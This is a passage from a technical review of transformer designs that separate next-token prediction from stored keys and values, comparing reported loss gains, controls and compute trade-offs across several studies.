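Other researchers arrived at similar designs while trying to give models more computation per prediction without enlarging the memory they keep. *Efficient Pretraining Length Scaling* (2025) describes a transformer that repeats each token, stores keys and values only for the first copy, and predicts the next token from the last.

Liu, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Decode-Branch Transformers*, provide a test that is independent of Monea and colleagues. Their model has a primary path, which works like an ordinary transformer and writes all the keys and values, and a branch that reads them and writes none. Both paths predict the next token, and the model mixes their probabilities:

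$$P(x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{primary}}(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{branch}}(x), \qquad \alpha \ge \tfrac12 .$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises with the confidence of the primary path. The path that supplies the memory therefore also gets at least half the weight in the prediction, although the separation hypothesis implies that the same path should not do both.

Liu and colleagues built this model in stages. In the simplest version, only the branch predicts, so prediction and memory are on separate paths. They then added connections that let the branch draw more on the primary path, and finally the mixture, which gives the primary path a share of the prediction. Each addition lowered the loss at every training budget they tested. If prediction and memory competed strongly, the mixture would have raised the loss. The comparison isn't decisive, because averaging two predictions often beats either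 one alone, and this benefit could outweigh the harm from competition.

Adding a second branch lowered the loss by a further 0.019 with about 2 billion training tokens and 0.018 with about 10 billion. The second branch adds computation, another table of token embeddings and another prediction to average, but no further separation between prediction and memory. Its effect is about as large as the advantage Monea and colleagues attribute to separation, so small differences in how two models use their extra computation could matter as much as the separation itself.

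Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026) completed the separation in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* by removing the prediction tokens' keys and values. Three of the four researchers behind the original design took part, so this is not an independent replication. For a model of about 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.896 to 2.867. The gain of 0.028 is less than half of what the original experiments found at similar sizes, perhaps because of the longer training or the different optimizer. There was no delayed-state control, so the extra computation may account for much of the gain.

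Restoring a 64-token window lowered the loss by another 0.005, so complete separation was slightly worse than incomplete separation, at least in this single pair of runs. Recent prediction tokens apparently contain something useful to later positions, and the benefit of making it available outweighs any competition this brings back.

Langford and colleagues also tried a version that uses less compute, in which each feed-forward block runs once per position, on a weighted average of the two hidden states, and sends its output to both. The prediction then influences the memory again, and later losses can reach the prediction's hidden state through the shared block. This version still gained 0.024 over its own control. Most of the improvement remains even though prediction and memory share the feed-forward computation, so any competition there seems to do little harm.

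Compute remains a limitation. With the same training compute, the complete separation did 0.006 worse than a standard transformer, which trained on more text. Starting with ordinary training and adding the separation later beat the standard model by 0.005 to 0.009.

### Two different values of 0.02

Wu and colleagues estimated a local myopia bonus of 0.02 for GPT-2, the same as the separated model's advantage over the delayed-state model. Both numbers concern how much worse a model performs when one hidden state serves two purposes, but they come from different comparisons.

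| | local myopia bonus | separated versus delayed state |
|---|---|---|
| memory of earlier positions | frozen after ordinary training | trains together with the predictions |
| weights for prediction and memory | two separate sets | one shared set |
| computation at the present position | one run through the layers | two runs, in both models |
| training text | 294 million tokens in sequences of 64 | 20 billion tokens in sequences of up to 4,096 |

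The first row makes the largest difference in principle. The local bonus measures how much better the present predictions could be if the memory stayed the same. Separation also lets the memory improve, because it no longer has to serve as a prediction too.

In the scalar model, the local bonus was only 0.010 because the past weight stayed at 1.4. If the past weight can change too, setting it to 2 and the present weight to 1 reduces the loss from 0.100 to zero. The gain from full separation is then ten times the local bonus, because most of it comes from improving the past weight.

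Langford and colleagues' late-start experiment could be extended to bring the two measurements closer together. A model that switched to separate streams after 42.5 billion tokens of ordinary training got 94% of the full gain by 100 billion tokens, with most of the benefit arriving within about 15 billion tokens of the switch. If researchers froze the input tokens' computation at the switch and trained only the prediction stream, with its own weights, any improvement would have to come from better use of an unchanged memory. Comparing that improvement with the one from training both streams would show how much ordinary training had limited the memory.
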